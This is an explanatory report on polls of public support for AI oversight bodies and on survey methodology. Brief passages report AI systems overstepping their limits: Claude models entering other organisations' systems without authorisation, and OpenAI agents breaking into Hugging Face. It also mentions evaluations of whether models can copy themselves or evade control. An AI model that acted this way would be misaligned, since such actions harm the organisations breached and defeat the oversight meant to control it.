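# Public understanding of AI oversight institutions, and whether information raises support for them

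## Oversight institutions and how opinion about them is measured

AI oversight institutions are public or independent bodies that test or monitor AI systems or regulate the companies that develop them. Some, such as the enforcers of the European Union's AI Act, have legal authority. Others, including the British and American government institutes that evaluate the most advanced models, can examine a new model only if its developer allows it.

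Pollsters usually find that large majorities support government oversight of advanced AI, and many of those supporters also say they know too little about the bodies that would do it. There are several possible explanations. People may hold a settled view that powerful products need an outside check without caring which body provides it, just as air passengers don't care what their aviation regulator is called. They may instead be answering without much thought, in which case learning the cost or hearing a good counterargument could eliminate the majority. A third possibility, familiar from debates over public support for science, is that people would be more supportive if they knew more. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing what the institutions can do and what survey answers measure.

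### What overseers do

In testing before release, a developer gives outside evaluators access to a model. The evaluators set it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. Britain's AI Security Institute also studies what it calls autonomy, meaning whether a model can do AI research on its own, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Whether the findings lead to action depends on who has the authority to act.

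An audit examines the company more than the model. The auditor checks whether the company runs the safety controls it claims to run, and whether they work. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and public companies have long been audited this way, on the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as formal notice to a designated government body, distinct from the looser, ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and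 OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten practices for handling rogue AI agents, including reporting, but Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes all ten as voluntary.

Licensing goes much further, requiring developers to get official permission before they build or sell a given class of model. A power to block a release is narrower, since developers may go ahead unless the regulator steps in against a particular model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, wants the US government to have that power for systems that pose an unacceptable national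 security risk. The same article contrasts American practice with the EU's AI Act, which legally requires makers of the most powerful models to carry out safety testing and report incidents.

A respondent asked about "regulating AI" may have any of these in mind, or something like car safety regulation, where government engineers crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set national standards. No American body does the equivalent of all three for AI models.

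### The British and American institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Developers grant that access under voluntary agreements, and the institute has no legal power to demand it.

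The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes a letter the institute published in September 2026, amid reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

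The government announced further plans at the same time, including one to examine how operators might report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised the plans for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

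The Biden administration set up the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, also in late 2023. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick wanted a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* also quotes him as saying "we're not going to regulate it". The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) analyses the order.

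NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and evaluating risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The remit does not include the power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. Cooperation has still been fairly wide. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to testing.

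By the end of 2026 the centre was in poor shape. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was slightly overstated, because in early December NIST was still inviting comments on one of the centre's drafts, about evaluation methods, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. Congress had been asking since August about missing reports on how safely particular models perform. The House Science Committee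 passed a bill in June to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The wider American setting is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to make the resulting framework public. On 29 September, after the run of incidents, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic,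 Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies undertook to monitor their models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the arrangement. The accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and The National Law Review notes that it does not name the auditors. In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

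This makes polls harder to interpret. Someone who tells an interviewer in late 2026 that the government should test AI models before release may want a law that makes testing compulsory, may be content with the voluntary scheme, or may not know that any scheme exists.

### Six things a poll can measure

Reports on public opinion often conflate measures that have little to do with one another. Six such measures recur in research on AI oversight.

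| Concept | What it captures | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of something | "Before today, had you heard of the AI Security Institute?" |
| Knowledge | Answering factual questions correctly | "Can the AI Security Institute stop a company from releasing an AI model?" (The right answer is no.) |
| Concern | Worry about a harm | "How worried are you that an AI system will cause a serious accident in the next ten years?" |
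| Trust | Belief that a body will do its job competently and honestly | "How much would you trust the AI Security Institute to report its test results truthfully?" |
| Salience | How important an issue is compared with others | "What is the most important issue facing the country today?" (Respondents answer in their own words.) |
| Support | Favouring a policy or institution | "Would you favour or oppose a law requiring government tests of powerful AI models before release?" |

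A care worker who has seen headlines about AI agents breaking into company networks might be very worried and readily favour compulsory testing, yet never have heard of the AI Security Institute. She might get every factual question about it wrong, name the cost of living as the country's most important issue, and say she trusts the institute "not much" because she has a low opinion of governments. A software engineer who has worked with the institute's published tools might know what it may and may not do and trust its staff, but be hardly worried about AI and oppose any licensing law. A poll that measured only support would record her as favouring oversight and him as opposing it, while a poll that measured only awareness and trust would do the reverse.

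Each of these measures can mislead. Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a quiz, because many respondents who rate themselves well informed then fail factual questions. People overstate their awareness because they dislike admitting ignorance and because a name like "AI Safety Institute" sounds familiar. Pollsters can check for this by adding an invented body to the list and counting how many respondents claim to know it. The American centre has had three names in three years, so someone who remembers the first may truthfully deny having heard of the third. Trust in an unfamiliar body is mostly a guess based on its name and on the respondent's view of government in general. When asked about concern, a respondent can tick "very concerned" for every item on a list of twenty, whereas an open question about the most important issue requires them to choose.

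### Who answers

A poll questions a few thousand people at most and generalises to millions, so its accuracy depends heavily on how those people were recruited. For a probability panel, the organiser draws addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites the people it reaches. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center and Gallup run such panels in the United States. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who typically sign up online for small payments. The pollster then weights their answers until the sample matches the country on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote.

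Weighting can correct a sample only for characteristics the pollster measures. People who fill in online questionnaires for money probably use AI tools more than other people of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education does not remove that difference. Careless answering also distorts results, especially when the true figure is small. Suppose 4 per cent of people have heard of an institute, and 6 per cent of a sample answer at random, half of them "yes". Measured awareness will then be about 6.8 per cent (0.94 × 4 + 3), and more than four in ten of the "yes" answers will be random.

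The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 1,000 people and a share of one half, that comes to 3.1 percentage points, the figure The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) gave for its October telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. The margin is larger for subgroups. It is 5.7 points among 300 Republicans and 8 points for the gap between 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats, so many reported party differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Weighting widens all of these margins. The formula also assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not, so a margin quoted for an opt-in poll holds only if weighting has made the volunteers resemble the population. The margin does not account for errors caused by bad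 question wording.

### How the question is put

Suppose one poll offers "not sure" as an answer and finds 60 per cent in favour of a new AI regulator, 15 per cent against and 25 per cent unsure. If a second poll leaves the option out and the unsure people divide as the others did, it will show 80 per cent in favour with no change in opinion. Survey researchers disagree about which figure is better. Some argue that leaving the option out produces non-attitudes, answers that people make up on the spot without any settled opinion. Others reply that "not sure" also lets people who have a view avoid the effort of working it out. The ratio of support to opposition, four to one in both polls here, is a safer guide than the size of the majority.

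In the agree/disagree format, the pollster reads out one statement and asks whether the respondent agrees. Some people agree with almost anything, out of politeness or fatigue. Pollsters can detect this by giving opposite statements to two random halves of the sample. If 75 per cent of one half agree that government should regulate AI, and 40 per cent of the other half agree that government should leave AI to the companies, the shares add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of people would have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

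A forced-choice question avoids that by naming both sides and making the respondent pick one, but it can leave out views that people hold. The Georgia poll asked voters to choose between government regulation of AI and companies regulating themselves, and nearly seven in ten chose government. Julie Durham, a Republican whom The Atlanta Journal-Constitution interviewed, wanted both: "I think it's got to be dual." A Democratic voter in the same article would have accepted regulation by an independent third party. Neither view was among the options. Support for government regulation might also be lower if the alternative were "keeping ahead of China" instead of companies regulating themselves. Choosing the alternative is a form of framing, which means changing opinion by stressing one consideration, with or without new facts.

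### Why random assignment matters

A poll may find that people who have heard of an AI safety institute support oversight more than people who have not, even if hearing about it changed nobody's mind. Suppose half of a country's people follow technology news. Of these, 70 per cent have heard of the institute and 80 per cent support oversight. Of the rest, 10 per cent have heard of it and 50 per cent support oversight. If hearing of the institute has no effect on support within either group, support will be 76 per cent among those who have heard of it and 57.5 per cent among those who have not. This gap of about 19 points arises entirely because people who follow technology news are more likely both to have heard of the institute and to support oversight. Controlling for education or age would not remove it unless those traits captured interest in technology.

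Asking the same people before and after they read a briefing does not settle whether the briefing changed their opinions either. Some will change their answers to please the interviewer, or because being asked again makes them think more about the question. If weeks pass between the two surveys, other events can also affect their answers, and there were many in September 2026. A public consultation survey gives every participant a briefing and arguments for and against. It shows what people think after reading the material, but without an unbriefed group for comparison, it cannot show how much the material affected their views.

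An information experiment randomly assigns some survey respondents to read an explanatory text, while the rest read nothing or an unrelated text. The text's effect on a person is the difference between the answer they would give after reading it and the answer they would give without it, but researchers can observe only one of these answers. Random assignment, unlike any other survey design, guarantees that the two groups are alike on average in education, party, worry, interest in technology and every other trait, including those no one thought to measure. The average answer of the group that did not read the text therefore estimates what the other group would have answered without it. The difference between the two averages, called the treatment effect, reflects the effect of the text plus sampling error.

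With random assignment, volunteers from an opt-in panel may give a sound estimate of whether a text changed their opinions, even if they are a poor guide to how many people in the country support an AI regulator. This holds only if the two groups did not drop out at different rates. The text may not affect other people as much, especially if the volunteers already know more about AI than the public does. The estimate also applies only to one particular text, read at one sitting. A paragraph on what the AI Security Institute does and a paragraph on what it cannot compel might well push opinion in opposite directions, though both provide information.

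## The case that the public already wants strong oversight

Some of the organisations that study AI regulation or campaign for it hold that a large majority of the public already wants binding rules for AI and somebody outside the companies to enforce them. They think a government could act on that today without first teaching voters what an AI safety institute does. These organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the AI Policy Institute, an American nonprofit that, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development.

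The AI Policy Institute, an American group, addresses its argument to politicians. Its publication *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME in 2024 that voters don't expect AI development to stop but don't trust industry with a free rein either, so they want "some third way". After another poll, in January 2025, he said in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that party leaders were free to do something else but should know that "their constituents very much want this".

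The British argument is more about trust. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained in late 2025 that the government had yet to propose a bill, although "the public have never wanted regulation more". Parker argues in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that people will trust AI more, and use it more readily, once developers have to prove it safe before sale. Her colleague Michael Birtwistle, in CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, compares AI with food, aviation and medicines, where meaningful incentives to manage harm already exist.

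If this reading is right, pollsters with no stake in the answer should find similar majorities. Those majorities should also persist across question wordings and from year to year, and include Republicans, whose party tends to resist regulation.

### The American polls of 2026

Between 15 and 18 May, Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,002 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file. Of these, 77 per cent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Asked which regulations should come first, 80 per cent chose those that protect the public interest and 19 per cent chose those that promote innovation.

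A month later, the polling company Verasight asked about specific powers in a survey it paid for itself. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the answers of 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June. Of these, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to disclose the safety test results of their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review of such systems before deployment. More than half of the sample strongly supported each of these measures. A smaller majority, 80 per cent, supported federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

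The 89 per cent probably overstates settled support for disclosure. Verasight's published answers to that question range from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" and add up to 100 per cent, with nobody unsure. When the same survey asked who should generally have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49 per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the companies, and 35 per cent were not sure. Some of those who were unsure must have backed disclosure only because that question had no "not sure" option. Even so, supporters of disclosure outnumbered opponents by eight to one.

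University polls also found majorities for AI oversight, though of very different sizes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 59 per cent wanted strict regulation of AI because of its potential risks, while 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. In the same survey, 91 per cent thought it very or somewhat important that the country establish guardrails for AI, including 74 per cent who chose "very". In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac's analyst Tim Malloy says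 about seven in ten would lean towards a candidate who favoured guardrails.

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults a week earlier, from 16 to 18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more of them wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, but very few wanted AI stopped completely, and most thought the United States needed to develop it faster than China. They held companies and government jointly responsible. These views are milder than the demand the AI Policy Institute describes, but compatible with it.

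The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a probability panel that makes this one of the better samples of the year. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP's story on Boston 25 News. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and could have called all of them very important, so the gap suggests that human control is a higher priority for the public.

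These surveys all preceded the accord of 29 September, in which the companies agreed to police themselves. Reuters and Ipsos polled voters just after it, over the six days ending on 5 October. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 57 per cent of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. Majorities in both parties still wanted stricter regulation. The accord had evidently not settled the matter for them, although news of it had had only a few days to spread.

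When asked to choose, most voters put caution on AI ahead of competition with China. Bloomberg's report on the Quinnipiac survey, carried as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), notes that 81 per cent put safety before innovation and 69 per cent also thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it was unclear which they would put first. An earlier Fox News poll, in December 2025, asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. The question concerned the pace of development and did not mention laws, so it does not show how much regulation voters would accept.

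### Eight questions about one idea

These polls all worded their questions differently, and the first section showed how much wording can matter. The AI Policy Institute tried to measure the effect on 10 and 11 June 2026 by asking about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Five questions made respondents choose between two approaches, and three asked whether they supported or opposed a single proposal. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

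| Question | For oversight | Against | Not sure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Choose:* mandatory safety standards or no regulation of developers | 78% | 8% | 14% | 82% | 77% |
| *Choose:* focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% |
| *Choose:* formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% |
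| *Choose:* required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% |
| *Choose:* government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | 67% | 61% |
| *Support or oppose:* a bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% |
| *Support or oppose:* a formal safety review set up by executive order | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% |
| *Support or oppose:* the government's existing testing with AI companies | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% |

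Across all eight questions, support for oversight never fell below 59 per cent and always exceeded opposition or the alternative by at least five to two. This is hard to explain by phrasing alone. Respondents with no view of their own would pick whatever sounded more reasonable, so they would favour oversight overwhelmingly over "no regulation", which few people would defend. But they should waver when the alternative is voluntary testing, faster innovation, or standards written by the people who understand the technology best. They should also waver when they read critics' warnings about slower progress and too much government influence, which all three support-or-oppose questions included. If the majority existed only in the phrasing, oversight should have lost or at least tied on one of the eight questions.

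Leaving out people who were not sure, support ranged from 72 to 91 per cent depending on the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute concedes on its website that the size of the majority "depends on the question". A politician can fairly conclude from the exercise that most voters lean towards oversight, but not that 78 per cent do.

The mildest arrangement on the list, the testing that the government already carries out with companies' agreement, had the least support. A bill making tests compulsory had 12 points more. This may be partly because some Democrats thought of the current administration when they read that "the federal government" was doing the testing, since only 56 per cent of them approved, against 65 per cent of Republicans.

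The test is limited because one organisation wrote all eight questions, and the only costs of oversight it mentioned were to industry and innovation, not to respondents' own finances. People who answer several similar questions in one sitting also tend to answer consistently, which would make weak opinions look firm. The institute says it showed some of its framings to separate halves of the sample, which would reduce this problem, but its toplines don't include separate sample sizes for the eight questions. Varying the wording also doesn't correct for any differences between panel members and other voters.

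The institute's most quoted figure, that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, comes from outside the eight. The institute asked people to agree or disagree with a one-sentence statement that included no objection. This is the survey format most prone to habitual agreement, so the 59 per cent deserves more weight.

### From January 2025 to June 2026

The AI Policy Institute had put a similar choice to Americans in its *AIPI Toplines* survey of 19 to 21 January 2025, when 73 per cent preferred safety mandates, 7 per cent preferred no regulation and 20 per cent were not sure. In June 2026 the figures were 78, 8 and 14 per cent. Three things changed between the two surveys, so the rise may not reflect growing support for mandates.

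Differences between the surveys could explain some of the 5-point rise. The 2025 survey sampled 1,228 online respondents, weighted to match the 2020 election result. The 2026 survey sampled likely voters, who follow politics more closely and so are probably less often unsure, and weighted them to the 2024 vote. The option also changed. In 2025, the mandate included a government oversight board, which had to certify that a company had properly accounted for extreme risks before the company could release a model. In 2026, the option mentioned "regulatory guardrails" but no board. The rise could also be due to chance, because the two published margins of error (3.5 and 4.2 points) combine to a margin of up to about 5.5 points for the difference between the surveys.

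The comparison does suggest that opinion is stable. In both 2025 and 2026, roughly ten people chose mandates for every one who chose no regulation, and the stricter version in 2025 drew nearly as much support as the looser one in 2026.

Quinnipiac's trend is cleaner because Quinnipiac put the same question to two random telephone samples. In April 2025, 69 per cent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. By March 2026 the figure was 74 per cent, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at about the same time, 65 per cent said the government had done too little. These surveys were all done before OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so the break-in and the alarm that followed may have hardened opinion but did not create the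 majority.

### Republicans and Democrats

In the January 2025 poll, 74 per cent of each party preferred mandates. By June 2026 Democrats were five points ahead, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of about 350. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest in the study as 11 points, on export controls. But its own toplines show wider gaps of 12 points on safety review versus AI opportunity, 12 on drug-style review, and 17 on one question about a ban.

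The gap between the parties varies even more in other pollsters' results. In the Fox News poll of May, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put the public interest before innovation. Reuters and Ipsos found 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans in favour of stricter government regulation. In the Georgia telephone poll, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found almost the same split, 82 to 61, on whether government should do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. The parties are close when a question names a purpose or a concrete duty, such as testing before release, and about 20 points apart when it is about "stricter" regulation or government doing more.

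Republicans may be reacting to the idea of government control, or they may hear "more" and "stricter" as criticism of a Republican president. The first explanation fits badly with a survey of 1,202 adults that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran in the summer of 2025. *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reports that, after weighing arguments from both sides, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats favoured government certification of AI models, which would put government in charge. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents agreed with the arguments against, that regulation could stifle innovation and that the private sector moves faster, but 77 to 84 per cent agreed that preventing harm was better than reacting to it.

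Many Republicans seem to be content with AI and the speed of its development and to want it regulated anyway. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarises an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 51 per cent of Republicans called AI good for society and 47 per cent bad, while 63 per cent of Democrats called it bad. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of each party thought it important to keep AI under human control.

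### Rules from a government few people trust

The claim of a public mandate is weakest on who would carry it out. In January 2026, 63 per cent of voters told Fox News (2026) that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely moved since 2023. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults told CBS News (2026) that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. When Fox asked voters in December 2025 to choose an overseer, 28 per cent chose the tech industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. In May 2026, 54 per cent assigned a great deal of responsibility to the industry and 51 per cent to the federal government.

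Supporters of the mandate view can reasonably reply that people distrust the companies more. Three-quarters of respondents to Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's poll, only 9 per cent thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

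Verasight also asked whom people trusted more in a live case to judge whether a model was safe, the US government or the developer, Anthropic. Some 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, although the same sample backed independent review by eight to one. That fits the mandate view, but it means the majority has endorsed a principle and left the choice of institution, and most of the detail, to someone else.

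### The British evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its main poll in early December 2025, a day after the technology minister had effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, 2025). Press coverage gave the main finding as 89 per cent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parker's more detailed account differs slightly, because it reports the questions about independence and powers separately. Among 1,928 adults, 89 per cent said it was important that AI be regulated independently, and 1 per cent said it was "not at all" important. On powers, 89 per cent wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, 85 per cent wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82 per cent wanted mandatory safety testing.

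It is easier to call something important than to choose it over something else, but the same survey also asked about trade-offs. It found that 89 per cent agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Some may have agreed out of politeness, but only 38 per cent agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. That 51-point gap shows that respondents did not all simply agree with every statement. Still, if everyone answered both questions, at least 27 per cent agreed with both, so the figures include some easy agreement or mixed feelings.

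An earlier survey with a better sample supports this. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the fieldwork, done in November 2024 on a probability panel for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of the 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that government or regulators be able to halt products that pose a risk of serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

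Both British surveys asked about AI in general, including uses such as policing, health care and finance. They are good evidence that people want a regulator, but weaker evidence of their views on testing frontier models, which is what the AI Security Institute does.

### Who paid for the polls

Critics of such polls can point out that the AI Policy Institute advocates caution and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants legislation, and that both institutes chose their own questions and headlines. If sponsorship inflated the results, their majorities should be larger than those found by pollsters with no position to defend. The last column of the table below leaves out people who gave no preference, which removes most of the difference between polls that offered "not sure" and polls that did not.

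| Pollster | Choice | Oversight | Alternative | Oversight, of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy), June 2026 | Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Fox News (news), May 2026 | Protect the public interest, or promote innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Rutgers (university), August 2026 | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | 70% |
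| AI Policy Institute (advocacy), June 2026 | Support or oppose a bill requiring tests before release | 71% | 13% | 85% |
| Verasight (polling company), June 2026 | Support or oppose independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | 89% |
| Quinnipiac University (university), September 2026 | Support or oppose independent standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% | 91% |

The advocacy group's results fall in the middle. On safety versus innovation, its figure is three points below Fox News's and eight above Rutgers's. On specific duties, its figures are below both Verasight's and Quinnipiac's. Nothing here suggests that the group is creating a false majority. Its opt-in sample does not seem to inflate support either, since Fox News and Quinnipiac, which use random samples, get figures as high or higher. In 2023 the group also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word,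 and it says the answers "tracked closely". That check is three years old, the group reported the result itself, and YouGov also relies on volunteers.

Sponsors have more influence over which questions people are asked. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, compiles favourable findings by Gallup and YouGov to argue for regulation. The selection in such a memo can be biased even if every number is accurate. Industry groups do the same. In June 2025 TechNet, which represents technology companies, had the polling firm Morning Consult survey more than 1,000 registered voters. According to RCR Wireless, most worried that China would overtake the United States in AI, and most preferred a national framework to state-led regulation.

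TechNet's result may be compatible with the AI Policy Institute's seemingly opposite finding a year later that only 16 per cent of voters would have barred states from regulating AI. Half of the institute's sample chose a middle option, letting states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. A voter who gave that answer could also have sincerely told TechNet's pollster that a national framework would be better.

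## The case that the support is broad but shallow

All of those majorities come from answers to questions that pollsters chose to ask. Sceptics accept the percentages but doubt that the support is strong. They think most people will endorse nearly any proposal that sounds like safety, rarely think about AI policy between surveys, and would not change their vote over it. If so, politicians can ignore the majority with little risk, and the first well-funded campaign against a bill may quickly shrink its support.

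### Opinions made up on the spot

The argument goes back to *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, a 1964 essay by the American political scientist Philip Converse. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, so Converse could check whether people who favoured a policy in one interview still favoured it in the next. On a typical issue, about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

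People may change their minds for good reasons. Converse tested for this by comparing answers from 1956, 1958 and 1960. If opinions change gradually, the 1956 answers should resemble those from 1960 less than those from 1958. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, the resemblance was about as weak over two years as over four. He concluded that a small group held fixed opinions on the question and that the rest had what he called "non-attitudes" and answered more or less at random.

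Some survey respondents give opinions on policies they know nothing about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion on it.

Support for AI oversight bodies may well be shallow, because the subject is technical, the bodies are obscure, and many respondents say they know too little about them. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) warned that the topic was probably new to most of their respondents. They wanted more work to make sure that such questions were not eliciting "pseudo-opinions".

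### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

Random answers would split about evenly, so they can't explain figures like 86 per cent on their own. The sceptic also needs a reason why careless answers would lean one way. The best-known candidate is agreement bias, people's tendency to agree with the statements in agree/disagree questions.

Survey respondents asked to judge a statement usually look first for reasons it might be true, and tired or bored ones stop there. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave the classic demonstration in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 per cent of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were. In a second group, given the reverse statement, 57 per cent agreed that social conditions were more to blame.

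Proposals about AI safety invite easy agreement, since few people can think of a reason against an off switch in the few seconds a survey allows. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements. It found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch, 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed, and 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Opposition never exceeded 8 per cent. The institute did not give a second group the opposite statements, so it is unclear how much of this support comes from people's habit of agreeing with survey statements.

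One comparison within the survey suggests that it is a lot. In another question, respondents could choose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. That rule is stricter because it would apply sooner, but it is close to "don't build it until you can control it". When mandatory safety standards were the alternative, 21 per cent chose the ban.

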